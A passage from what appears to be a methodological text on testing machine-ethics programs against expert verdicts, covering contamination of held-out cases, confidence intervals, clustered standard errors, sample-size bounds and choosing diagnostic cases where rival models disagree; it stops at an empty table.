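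Anderson and Anderson also report that a majority sided with the program on every question, and take this as a sign of consensus. The 17 disagreements fell on 11 questions, and no question had more than two dissenters, so six questions had two dissenters and five had one. Because the project's ethicist never dissented, the four outsiders split evenly on those six questions, and the ethicist's vote made the majority.

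Refusal of treatment was the most contested of the four areas. MedEthEx had trained on the same dilemma, and in 2006 its team had given agreement among biomedical ethicists as one reason for starting there.

In one held-out question about the car, the driver is alone, sees a bale of hay in the lane and starts to brake. If braking makes a collision equally unlikely whether or not the car takes over, then taking over and not taking over differ only in how far they respect the driver's autonomy. The same is true of a training case in which the driver avoids an object by moving into a clear lane. GenEth represents a case by the differences between its two actions, so it would treat these as the same case and could not have answered them differently.

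In the other question, the driver is slightly over the speed limit. He is less reckless than the driver who was far over it and has less excuse than the one speeding to a hospital, so the training verdicts on those two do not settle his case. If the ethicist entered the same speed numbers for him as for the hospital driver, the published principle has the car take control. Most of the five ethicists apparently agreed, and because they could easily have thought the car was interfering too much, one answer like this is better evidence than several about hay.

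### A neural network trained on Jack and Jill

Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, describes a neural network that learns to sort moral cases into permissible and impermissible without the explicit rules that the early medical programs used. Each case follows a template in which Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, usually with one or more motives or consequences, such as making money, taking revenge or saving many innocent lives. The network reads the case one phrase at a time, then outputs a number near 1 for permissible or −1 for impermissible.

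In this test, which was much larger than the earlier ones, Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267. He gives detailed results for cases in which the action frees someone from an imposed burden. He designed these cases to mimic one common view of abortion. The intended verdicts were that killing for this reason is impermissible and allowing someone to die for this reason is permissible. The training set included four cases of each kind, and the network classified all 33 test cases of each kind as intended.

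These 66 correct answers are less impressive than they sound, because the verb alone determines the verdict in this group. The rule "killing is wrong, allowing to die is fine" would also get all 66 right. It would fail elsewhere in the set, since the network also had to learn that Jill may kill Jack in self-defence to protect innocent people. But the test cases recombine a small stock of phrases from the training cases, and Guarini supplied the answers himself rather than taking them from a panel of ethicists. A high score therefore shows that the network learned the pattern he built into the template.

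He also tried inputs unlike the training cases, all of which had included a motive or a consequence. Given only the statement that Jack kills Jill, the network answered "impermissible". He then replaced the verb with a code that was new to the network, leaving only the fact that someone gains freedom from a burden, and it answered "permissible". The network was more likely to get these two cases wrong than most of the 267, and its answers suggest that it had learned whether each feature counts for or against permissibility.

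A network can give the right verdict on a held-out case but represent the case in an unexpected way, which counting correct answers would not reveal. In one case, Jill kills Jack to escape an imposed burden (nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy). Guarini's network classified this as impermissible, as intended, but he found that its internal representation of the case was closer to those of the permissible cases than to those of the impermissible ones. He attributes this to the many training cases in which the same features went with permissible actions.

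### Predicting an engineering board's citations

A larger source of expert judgements, outside medicine, is the Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an American body. The board publishes opinions on engineers' conduct, citing the society's code and the board's own earlier cases. In *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, McLaren (2003) used such opinions to build SIROCCO, a program that predicts which principles and past cases are relevant to a new situation, but not whether the engineer acted ethically.

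Citations are harder to match by luck than verdicts. If a board cites three provisions from a code of 75, there are 67,525 possible sets of three, compared with two possible verdicts. But boards cite some provisions constantly, such as the duty to protect the public, so a program that always suggested the most frequently cited provisions would appear more capable than it is.

McLaren addressed this by comparing SIROCCO with two alternatives. SIROCCO stores the links that boards make between abstract principles and particular facts when they explain their decisions. One alternative was SIROCCO without these links, and the other was a program that simply searched the full text of the cases. SIROCCO did better than both. The comparison helps estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio because it shows how well a program can do on the same cases without the part that is supposed to matter.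 MedEthEx was not compared with any such alternative. Comparing it with the bare ordering and with coin flips would have immediately shown how little the 14 cases tested.

Researchers are now using language models to revisit this board's opinions. *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) describes a tool that extracts nine kinds of element from the text of a case, including roles, obligations, actions and constraints, and compares the case with precedents. In the paper's example, Case 24-2, an engineer uses AI in design work. The tool extracted more than 130 elements from the case, and a user then reviewed and corrected them.

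The text of Case 24-2 contains the board's analysis and conclusions as well as the facts. The extracted elements include a causal chain from the engineer's lack of competence to the violation of an obligation, which is close to a verdict. Rauch and Weber say that such cases make it possible to validate the system, but this is true only if someone first removes everything the board wrote after the facts. Otherwise the tool can find the verdict in its input. The people who correct the output would also have to work without having read the board's opinion.

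Rauch (2026), in *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation*, reports a more direct test. Using these structured elements, the system found the precedents cited by boards more often than did a baseline that compared sections of the text by overall similarity of meaning. Like McLaren's comparison, this tests the system against an alternative on a task where success by chance is unlikely. In a second study, evaluators trained in engineering judged the tool's five ways of presenting a case helpful. Their judgment is a good reason to offer the tool to a committee, but it does not measure agreement with the board.

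### Language models that may have read the answers

The makers of MedEthEx knew which four cases the program had been trained on. People outside the developer usually don't know this about a language model, which is trained on a large part of the public internet. *Contamination* occurs when the training text includes the test cases, and perhaps their answers. Several articles that are freely available online describe Buchanan and Brock's patients and list the verdicts in tables. If a language model got all six cases right today, it might have memorized the verdicts.

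The effect on a score is easy to calculate. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the verdicts and gets a share *a* of the others right, its score is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*

A score of 90% could therefore come from a model that has memorised none of the verdicts and gets 90% of them right, or from one that has memorised 80% of them and guesses the rest with a 50% chance of being right.

Having read the ethics literature does not by itself count against a model, just as it does not count against human ethicists to have read Buchanan and Brock. A model that has read a thousand discussions of informed consent may have learned how ethicists think about refusals of treatment, which is what its users want. But it may have learned only the verdicts on the cases discussed, so users need to test it on cases it has not read about.

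For moral tests, the evidence of contamination is mostly indirect. Kilov and colleagues found that language models did worse, relative to people, on new scenarios than on published vignettes. The relevant facts were harder to find in the new scenarios, which may be enough to explain the difference. But the published vignettes could also have been in the models' training data, while the new scenarios could not. Researchers could separate the two explanations by writing new vignettes in the old style, with the relevant facts easy to find. If the models did well on these, the difficulty of finding the facts would explain the difference, but if they did badly, memorization would partly explain the high scores on the published vignettes.

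In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than a thousand new school arithmetic problems to match the style and difficulty of a popular public test. Some models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems word for word also tended to drop more. So contamination raised some models' scores more than others', and it did not account for most of what the best models could do. It is hard to guess whether moral vignettes would show the same pattern. A model can learn a method for arithmetic and apply it to any numbers, but it is less clear that it could learn the experts' standard in ethics and apply it to new cases in the same way.

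A developer can look for contamination without writing a new test by searching the training text for long runs of words from the test questions, but this misses paraphrases. In 2023, Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a fairly small model on reworded test questions that such searches did not catch, and its scores rose to the level of GPT-4, then the leading model. Moral dilemmas are especially likely to appear in training text as paraphrases because people retell them. For decades, philosophers have discussed whether to push a man off a footbridge, in many different wordings and usually giving an opinion.

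Outsiders can test whether a model was trained on a test file with a method that Yonatan Oren and colleagues published in 2023, provided they can see the probability the model assigns to a given text. The order of questions in a test file is usually arbitrary, so a model that wasn't trained on the file has a 1% chance of assigning the published order a higher probability than each of 99 random shuffles. A clear preference for the published order is strong evidence that the model was trained on the file, but the lack of one proves little, since the training data may have included the questions individually from other sources.

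A researcher can also change one fact in a moral case so that the verdict should change, and check whether the model's verdict changes too. If the religious patient's long-standing beliefs are replaced with a conviction he acquired that morning from a stranger, his refusal looks much less autonomous, and a model that still answers "accept" may be reciting the verdict on the original case. It may also have missed the change, or its answer may reflect a defensible view about sudden conversions, so the researcher needs expert verdicts on the altered case as well.

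The safest held-out cases are ones that did not exist when the model was trained. Because the engineering board publishes its opinions, a researcher could give a model only the facts of each new case, record its answer, and compare it with the board's. But new opinions appear slowly, and each is a safe test only until the next generation of models is trained on it.

### How repeated use wears out a held-out set

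A test's answers can also leak when nobody has published them, because each score gives some information about them. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an extreme example in 2015, which can be applied to a test of 100 two-option dilemmas with secret verdicts. Someone who knows nothing about ethics submits 101 sets of random answers and learns only the score of each. She reverses every set that scored below 50, then gives each dilemma the answer that most of the resulting sets give. The sets are now slightly better than chance on average, and the majority vote combines their advantages. Her final answers will score about 79 on average, but she would be right only half the time on new dilemmas.

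Honest developers do a milder version of this whenever they try a change, check the test score and keep the change if the score went up. This inflates the score more when there are more attempts relative to the size of the test. With 10,000 dilemmas instead of 100, the same trick with 101 random submissions would yield only about 53%. On a test the size of GenEth's, which had 11 held-out questions, a handful of attempts would be enough to make the score unreliable.

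In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a way for developers to reuse a held-out set many more times before it becomes unreliable. The developers never see the set and instead query it through a program. If the model scores about the same on the training and held-out cases, the program returns the training score, which the developers already know. If the scores differ by more than a chosen amount, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. The method works best with large sets, so a team with 50 expert verdicts would do better to keep them hidden and test the model on them only once.

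Heavy reuse has sometimes done less harm than this reasoning suggests. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new versions of two image-recognition tests that researchers had used for years. Accuracy fell by between 3 and 15 percentage points, but the models kept nearly the same ranking. They concluded that the new images were probably a little harder, and that researchers had not simply tuned their models to the old ones. Those tests contained tens of thousands of images with fairly uncontroversial labels, whereas value models have mostly been tested on a few dozen cases, often written by the models' own makers.

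## How many cases are needed

A test on a few dozen cases can show that a value model is bad, but not that it is very reliable. To work out the numbers under ideal conditions, suppose a team freezes its model, draws cases at random from the ones its users will face, and asks an expert for a verdict on each. The team wants to know the model's true agreement rate *p*, the share of all such cases on which it would match the expert.

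The chance of *n* agreements in a row is *p*ⁿ. A model with an agreement rate of 80% would match six out of six verdicts 26% of the time, so a perfect score on six cases is no surprise from a model that gets one patient in five wrong. The usual *95% lower confidence limit* is the rate at which a perfect score would have had only a 5% chance:

*p*ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model agrees with the experts on six out of six cases, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its agreement rate is above about 61%. Fourteen out of fourteen raises that lower limit to about 81%. For larger tests of *n* cases with full agreement, the limit is close to 1 − 3/*n*. The 95% confidence level means that teams who calculate their limits this way will set them too high in at most 5% of tests.

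Each miss makes the test longer. This table gives the smallest number of random cases that will support each claim.

| Claim about the agreement rate | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The team has to choose the number of cases in advance. Suppose it plans for 59 cases, gets one miss, and extends the test to 93, hoping for no more misses. A model with a true rate of exactly 95% passes at one stage or the other 7.5% of the time, instead of the 5% the team would report.

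The limits for six and fourteen cases do not apply to the early medical programs that were tested on those numbers. Pontier and Hoorn had fitted their program to its six verdicts, and MedEthEx's 14 cases were all the remaining cases that its coding allows, not a random sample. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish *benchmark accuracy*, which is how well a system does on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. NIST, the US standards institute, explains in *New Report*, its announcement of their guide, that intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for which questions happened to be in the test. MedEthEx's benchmark accuracy on its 18 coded cases is 100%, with no uncertainty, but its generalized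 accuracy on hospital patients is unknown because nobody sampled any patients.

### Scores with some misses

For a test with misses, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval applies the same reasoning to both ends. Its lower end is the agreement rate at which a score at least as high as the observed one would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the rate at which a score at least as low would have that chance. Because the 5% is split between the two ends, the lower end for six out of six falls from 61% to 54%.

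Many researchers use a simpler formula, the normal approximation. It takes the observed share *p̂* and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*).

| Agreements | Normal approximation | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 100% to 100% | 54% to 100% |
| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 55% to 99.7% |
| 45 of 50 | 82% to 98% | 78% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 84% to 96% | 82% to 95% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 88% to 92% |

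The approximation is least accurate on small tests, which are typical for value models. After a perfect score, it leaves no uncertainty about the true agreement rate, and its intervals can include impossible rates such as 109%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models whose true accuracy they knew. Even with 100 questions, the approximation's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

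Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval wider than necessary. They recommend either the Wilson interval, which runs from 60% to 98% for nine out of ten, or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian interval assumes that all agreement rates were equally likely before the test. After *k* agreements in *n* cases, the agreement rate has a Beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k* + 1. The interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end, so for nine out of ten it runs from 59% to 98%. Any of these intervals would improve on common practice, since *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such calculations, notes that researchers have mostly reported language-model scores without error bars.

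### Several experts answering the same questions

Writing new cases and getting verdicts on them is slow, so a team might ask ten experts about the same six patients and count 60 verdicts. If the experts agree with one another, the extra verdicts add almost no evidence, because the model will agree with either all ten experts or none of them on each patient. The team still has only six independent results, so a perfect score supports only "above 61%", not the "above 95%" that the table lists for 59 or more.

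Statisticians describe this with the *intraclass correlation* ρ. Here it measures how strongly agreement with one expert on a question predicts agreement with another expert on the same question. With *m* experts per question, the variance of the score is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor called the *design effect*:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of answers by this factor gives the equivalent number of independent answers. If ρ is 0.5, ten experts judging six patients give the equivalent of 60 ÷ 5.5, or about 11, independent answers. Even an unlimited number of experts judging those patients would give the equivalent of only 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical chatbots that give way to users' false claims, makes the same kind of adjustment when planning how to check an automated judge against human raters. If the correlation between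 two raters is 0.5, adding the second rater to every item reduces the variance by only 25%, whereas an independent rater would halve it.

Nobody has to guess ρ if the answers are available. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors*, which social scientists use for data that come in related groups. A standard error is the typical size of the random error in a score. For answers grouped by question, its square is

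(1/*N*²) Σ_q (Σ_i (*s*_qi − *s̄*))²

where *N* is the total number of answers, *s*_qi is 1 if expert *i*'s answer to question *q* matches the model and 0 otherwise, and *s̄* is the overall share of matches. The formula adds up the deviations within each question before squaring them, so two misses on one question increase the error more than two misses on different questions.

The published results of GenEth's Ethical Turing Test are detailed enough for this calculation. Outside ethicists gave four answers to each of 28 questions, and 95 of the 112 answers matched the program's. Five questions had one dissenter and six had two. A question with no dissenters has a deviation of 4 − 4 × 0.848 = 0.61, and a question with two has a deviation of −1.39. The squares of all 28 deviations add up to 18.7, which gives a standard error of 3.9 percentage points, compared with 3.4 if the 112 answers are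 treated as independent. Accounting for the grouping of answers by question widens the interval only slightly, from 78–91% to 77–92%, because the dissents were fairly scattered across questions (ρ is about 0.1).

The majority of the ethicists agreed with the program on all 11 questions outside the training set. Even if Anderson and Anderson had drawn those questions at random, this result would only support the claim that the program agrees with the majority verdict on more than 76% of questions. Asking a hundred more ethicists the same 11 questions would not raise that limit.

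In large AI evaluations the correction can be much bigger. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on a reading test with many questions about each passage. The clustered error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44, so the ordinary error made the score look about three times as precise as it was.

Variations on one story have the same effect as several questions about one passage. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied school arithmetic problems generated by changing the names and numbers in a template. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of a model's score across draws was 2.7 percentage points. When they were ten versions each of ten templates, it rose to 9.2 points, and intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only about half the time. Moral test sets often have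 this structure. METHAD's developers made copies of cases with one value changed, and Guarini built all his cases from a single template. A test of ten dilemmas in ten versions each may provide little more evidence than a test of ten dilemmas, although versions that change the right verdict will add more than versions that change a name.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few questions. Bowyer and colleagues found that they gave intervals too narrow in small tests. Of the methods compared, only a Bayesian model of the clusters worked at every test size. Applied to experts, the model gives each question its own agreement rate, scattered around an overall rate. The researcher draws thousands of possible values for the overall rate and the amount of scatter, weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed counts, and takes the interval from the weighted values.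 Qiu suggests estimating ρ from earlier results on other questions and widening the ordinary interval to match. With this correction, intervals for scores based on single attempts at each problem again contained the true score 93–98% of the time.

Answers can also be related because the same person gave them. An ethicist who gives unusual weight to autonomy will depart from a model on many questions. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which surveyed 132 people on 20 scenarios, allows for both kinds of grouping by adjusting separately for each participant and each scenario. Allowing for people's habits can change how many people are needed. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters per item for a dataset of toxic comments rose from 9 to 20 when the analysis assumed that different groups of raters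 had handled different batches.

Asking a language model the same question repeatedly doesn't create new cases either. It averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but not the randomness in which questions were chosen for the test. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second answer to each question cuts the variance of the score by a third, and more answers can cut it by at most two thirds in total.

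### When the makers fitted or chose the model

All these limits assume a frozen model. Makers who search through many rules for one that matches the verdicts need more cases, because one of the wrong rules may match by luck. If the number of candidate rules is finite and the makers fixed the list before they saw any verdicts, a simple formula bounds how many more cases they need.

1. Call a rule bad if it disagrees with the expert on more than a share ε of all cases. It matches one random case with a probability below 1 − ε.
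2. It matches *m* independent random cases with a probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*).
3. If there are |H| candidate rules, the chance that any bad one matches all *m* cases is at most |H| × e^(−ε*m*).
4. To keep this chance down to δ, the makers need

*m* ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With confidence 1 − δ, any rule on the list that matches the expert on this many random cases will disagree with the expert on at most a share ε of new ones. *Occam's razor* (Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, 1987) gave this type of result its usual name, because the result shows why a match is better evidence when the rule comes from a short list.

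For the 175 rules that respect the ordering of MedEthEx's cases, with a tolerated error of 10% and a confidence of 95%, the bound is (5.16 + 3.00) ÷ 0.1, or 82 random cases. For a single frozen rule, the first term is zero and the bound is 30, close to the exact figure of 29 in the table. A team that tries twenty finished models on one test and reports a perfect scorer needs 60 cases.

The number of cases needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, so doubling the number of rules adds only seven cases at this level of error. Suppose Pontier and Hoorn had considered every weight from 0.01 to 1.00, in steps of 0.01, for both harm and benefit, with and without their bonus rule. They would have had 20,000 candidates, and 129 random patients would be enough. With six patients, the bound guarantees an agreement rate of only 12%, much worse than tossing a coin. The bound is loose here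 because thousands of those settings give the same advice in nearly every case.

If no rule matches every verdict, the makers need far more cases. By the corresponding bound, 409 cases are enough for them to be 95% confident that none of the 175 rules has a true error rate more than 10 points above its error rate in the test.

Fewer cases are needed when they are chosen well, because each answer can settle many others. The bound of 82 random cases is for rules that cover only 18 kinds of case, and an ethicist could answer all 18. MedEthEx's four training verdicts eliminated all but three of the 175 rules. Or suppose an ethicist overrides a certain kind of refusal once the risk of death passes some threshold, which could be any whole percentage from 0 to 100. The bound for these 101 rules is 77 random cases, but someone who asks about a risk near 50%, then about the middle of whichever half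 remains, and so on, will find the threshold in seven questions.

The number of cases can be reduced only so far. Four yes-or-no answers have only 16 possible patterns, so for some pattern at least 11 of the 175 rules would have fit the answers. MedEthEx's four verdicts left fewer rules because they happened to lie close to the line between refusals the ethicists would accept and those they would challenge.

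The reduction in cases also depends on strong assumptions. The ethicist must follow the ordering without exception, the coding must include everything that matters, and every answer must be right. If the true threshold is 30% and the ethicist answers the first question wrongly, the search will settle near 50%, and no later answer will contradict it. If each answer has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all seven are right is only 70%.

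A team can combine the two approaches by using a few well-chosen cases to find a rule, freezing the rule, and testing it on 29 unused random cases. A perfect score on those supports "above 90%" whether or not the ordering holds. For MedEthEx, this takes about 33 verdicts, compared with 82 for fitting and testing on the same random cases.

### Learning from many people at once

Researchers need fewer verdicts from each person if they can also use other people's. Suppose a hospital's ethicists accept a certain kind of refusal in 80% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points between individuals. A new ethicist accepts two such refusals out of four. Four answers are few, and a rate as low as 50% is unusual in her group. If the ethicists' rates follow a Beta distribution, the group's record counts as much as ten of her answers, eight of them acceptances. The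 combined estimate is (8 + 2) ÷ (10 + 4), or 71%. The group's record would count for more if the ethicists were more alike.

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In each of 13 scenarios, the visitor chooses between two outcomes that kill different characters, such as three elderly pedestrians or three passengers. Kim and colleagues described each outcome by 18 features, including how many of the characters were old, young or doctors. For each outcome, they multiplied each feature by the weight a person gives it and added the results. They then converted the difference between the two totals into a probability that the person would choose to swerve.

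The researchers had only eight answers from each person, far too few to determine 18 weights. With cases in general position, 18 weights can match every possible pattern of eight answers. They therefore used a *hierarchical Bayesian model*, which treats each person's weights as a random draw from a distribution for the group. The model learns the group's average weights, how much people differ on each feature, and which weights are correlated. For example, someone who values infants highly probably values pregnant women highly too, so one answer can provide information about both weights.

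Kim and colleagues compared the hierarchical model with three simpler ones. Two used the same weights for everyone, either on the individual characters or on the 18 features. The third used separate weights for each person, fitted without anyone else's answers. They sampled groups of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 from 10,000 visitors who had completed all 13 scenarios. They fitted each model to every member's first eight answers and used it to predict the other five.

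The predictions of the hierarchical model and the two models with shared weights improved steadily as the groups grew. The model that treated people separately did not improve, because it had eight answers per person however large the group was. The hierarchical model's lead over that model measures the benefit of pooling answers across people, and its lead over the models with shared weights measures the benefit of letting people's weights differ.

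The researchers also had response times, which they had not used to fit the weights. Among 1,727 American visitors, responses took longer when the model gave the two choices nearly equal probabilities. This suggests that the model captured not just people's answers but also which dilemmas they find hard.

Pooling pulls the model's estimates of a person's weights towards the group's until that person has answered many questions, so the model will at first underestimate how far a principled dissenter differs from the group. The visitors were also members of the public who chose to use the website, so a model could predict their answers well and still give a hospital little information about its ethicists.

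When a case has only a few features, one person's answers may be enough. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) used data from 132 people who each made 40 choices between two patients for a single kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. For each person, the researchers fitted models to 20 choices and predicted the other 20, without using anyone else's answers. A small decision tree got 77% right and a small neural network 82%. Eight language models given the same 20 choices as examples got between 51% and 64% right, and most did little or no better than they had without the examples.

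The 82% is an average over 132 people. Each person's test has only 20 choices, and a score of 16 out of 20 has an exact interval from 56% to 94%. A study like this can therefore show that the method usually works but leave each person unsure how well it works for them.

Researchers can try to ask fewer questions by choosing each one based on the person's earlier answers, as in the search for a threshold. This is called *active learning*. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues tested it on simulated people, asking each up to 50 questions and checking the learned weights on 1,000 further comparisons. Chosen questions did better than random ones as long as the simulated people kept the same weights and the learning program assumed the right kind of rule. When simulated people weighing ten features changed their weights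 after 20 or 30 questions, chosen questions did no better than random ones and sometimes did worse, because the program had picked them to fit the old weights. The advantage also shrank or disappeared when the simulated people followed if-then rules but the program assumed they used weights.

Keswani and colleagues think real moral judgements may well break these assumptions. They cite a study of kidney decisions in which many participants' weights shifted from one day to the next. A team that chooses its questions this way should therefore keep some randomly chosen questions for testing, because if the program's assumed rule is the wrong kind, its choice of questions will rest on the same mistake.

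## Choosing cases on which rival models disagree

An ethicist's verdict on a patient can't be evidence for one value model over another if both models give the same advice about that patient. Suppose a model that has captured the experts' standard matches any given verdict with probability 0.9. If both models advise trying again, the verdict is equally probable whichever model is right, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1. If one advises trying again and the other advises accepting, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, in favour of the model that matches the ethicist's verdict.

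A *rival model* is another model, often a simpler one, that might explain the same verdicts. A *diagnostic case* is one on which two rival models give different verdicts. Such cases are rare in ordinary use when both models are good. If there are two possible actions and each model agrees with the experts 95% of the time, the models can differ on at most 10% of cases, because whenever they differ, one of them disagrees with the experts.

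Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, faced the same problem with programs that recognise handwritten digits, since very different programs score almost perfectly on ordinary images. They generated images that one program classified as a 7, for example, and another as a 3. They showed 30 people 720 such images and 100 ordinary ones. Whatever people answered, at least one program in each pair had to fail to match them. The program that best predicted their answers had learned what each digit looks like, whereas most of its rivals had learned only how to tell digits apart.

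### Two diagnostic refusals

Pontier and Hoorn weight avoiding harm at 0.74 and doing good at 0.52, but their program would match the same six verdicts if these weights were swapped. Separating the two versions requires a case in which avoiding harm conflicts with doing good.

A man is blind in his right eye and has an infection that will soon destroy the sight in his left. Drops would save the left eye, and an operation would restore the right. He refuses both because of a false rumour. His doctor has time to try to change his mind about only one before it is too late for either.

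| The doctor argues for | Autonomy | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Total, published weights | Total, swapped weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drops | −0.5 | 1 | −1 | −0.28 | −0.72 |
| The operation | −0.5 | −1 | 1 | −0.72 | −0.28 |

The autonomy numbers are equal, so the answer depends only on which of the other two weights is larger. The stakes are equal too, since either treatment would leave him with one good eye. If the infection threatened his life instead, even an ethicist who ranked benefit above harm would probably choose the drops.

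The case is diagnostic only under some codings. A coder might count the saved eye as both a benefit and an avoided harm, as MedEthEx did with the religious patient's probable death. Both actions would then have the same beneficence number, and every model with a positive weight for avoiding harm would choose the drops.

The second case tests where full autonomy begins. The published program adds its 2-point bonus only when the autonomy number is exactly 1. A rival that adds the bonus from 0.8 upwards would match the same six verdicts, because none of those patients has an autonomy number between 0.5 and 1. Suppose a patient who has refused medication on religious grounds for twenty years now refuses a life-saving antibiotic, but his religious leader is at the bedside and answers some of the doctor's questions for him. A coder might enter 0.9 for the autonomy of accepting. With the other numbers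 as in case 2, the published program gives 0.76 for trying again and −0.36 for accepting, so it would have the doctor try again. The rival gives 1.64 for accepting, so it would have the doctor accept the refusal.

MedEthEx's scale has only whole numbers from −2 to 2, so a coder would have to enter 1 or 2 for this patient. These values become 0.5 and 1 when halved to fit Pontier and Hoorn's scale, and the two models would agree either way. A coarse scale can therefore hide a disagreement that would matter to a real patient.

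Pontier and Hoorn describe another useful case. A fully autonomous request for euthanasia would get the same numbers as the religious patient's refusal, so their program would accept it, although many countries forbid euthanasia. No change to the weights could make the program treat the two patients differently. A rival model could do so if it had an extra feature that distinguished refusing treatment from asking to be killed. Ethicists' verdicts on the request would show whether the feature is needed.

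### Counting only the disagreements

When two models answer the same two-option cases, both, neither or only one may match the expert on each case. Cases where both or neither match cannot show which model is better. If the two models are equally close to the experts, each is equally likely to be the one that matches in any remaining case.

The *sign test* assumes that each model is equally likely to win each diagnostic case. The chance that a particular model wins all six cases is then 1/64. If either model could have turned out better, the test is two-sided and the chance doubles to 2/64, or *p* = 0.03. Five wins out of five give *p* = 0.06, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. If the better model loses one case, it needs eight wins out of nine to pass, and if it loses two, it needs ten out of twelve. The cases also have to be independent, because six versions of the man with the infected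 eye would provide little more evidence than one.

Quinn McNemar introduced a version of this test in 1947, and *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) explains how to use it to compare two machine-learning models.

If two models disagree on 10% of ordinary cases, a team needs an average of 60 random cases to find six disagreements, but only six cases if it picks ones on which the models disagree. A random set of 60 has only a 56% chance of containing at least six disagreements, and the team would need 91 cases for a 90% chance.

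Six cases are enough only if the better model wins them all. A model that wins 80% of diagnostic cases has a 26% chance of winning six in a row. To give the better model an 80% chance of passing the test, the team needs 20 diagnostic cases, or about 200 random ones.

A large test can therefore contain much less evidence than its size suggests. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compared two versions of a system on the same 200 questions about videos. On 35 questions, exactly one version was right, with one version right on 18 and the other on 17. The effective sample size for this comparison is 35, and the true difference in accuracy would have to be about 8 percentage points for such a test to detect it 80% of the time.

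Small tests also exaggerate the differences they detect, because only a lucky result is large enough to be statistically significant. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives an example with 500 test items and a true difference of 2 points, where the significant results would show a difference of about 4 points on average. With 2,000 items, the exaggeration would almost disappear. Five hundred items would also be enough if the models agreed on 97.5% of them, because a 2-point lead would then mean winning the disagreements by about 11 to 1.

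### What choosing costs

A model's score on cases chosen because rival models disagree does not estimate how often it agrees with experts in ordinary use. Suppose two models differ on 10% of ordinary refusals, and the experts side with the first model every time. On the other 90%, both models match the experts 95% of the time. On a test of six cases where the models differ, the first scores 100% and the second 0%. In ordinary use, the first would agree with the experts 95.5% of the time and the second 85.5%.

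In *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) compared six neural networks as models of how people judge the similarity of faces, using three sets of face pairs and 30 people for each set. Neither random pairs nor pairs spaced evenly from identical to very different singled out a best network. On the evenly spaced pairs, all six came close to the highest score that differences between people would allow. On pairs chosen to make the networks disagree, one network did significantly better than the other five, and it did so again on a second chosen set. Golan and colleagues use scores on such pairs to compare models, not to measure how good any of them is.

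A team can still learn something about how the models compare in ordinary use if it chooses at random among ordinary cases on which they differ. Suppose a hospital has coded 600 past refusals. It runs both models on all of them, finds 60 disagreements, and asks an ethicist about 20 picked at random from the 60. If the ethicist agrees with the first model on 16 and the second on 4, the first model's agreement rate is 60 percentage points higher on the disagreements and so about 6 points higher overall. To estimate each model's agreement rate, the hospital would also need verdicts on a random sample of the other 540.

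This is impossible with invented patients like the man with the infected eye, because nobody knows how often hospitals see such patients. Invented cases can also be so odd that the ethicist has no settled view. In the digit experiment, people could reject both programs' answers, and they often did when an image looked like noise. If the ethicist has to choose one of two actions and picks at random, one of the models still gets a win. The ethicist should therefore be able to answer that either action is acceptable. The team should leave those cases out of the sign test and report how many there were.

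Whether a case is diagnostic also depends on which rival models the team considered. The infected eye case distinguishes between two orderings of harm and benefit, but not between the published program and a rule that always puts preventing harm first.

### Baselines

Every value model should have to beat some very simple rivals. One always gives the more common verdict, another applies a single rule, and a third gives every duty the same weight. If ethicists would accept 85% of the refusals in a hospital, the first agrees with them 85% of the time by always answering "accept". The table shows how such rivals do on Buchanan and Brock's six patients.

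| Model | Matches out of six |
|---|---|
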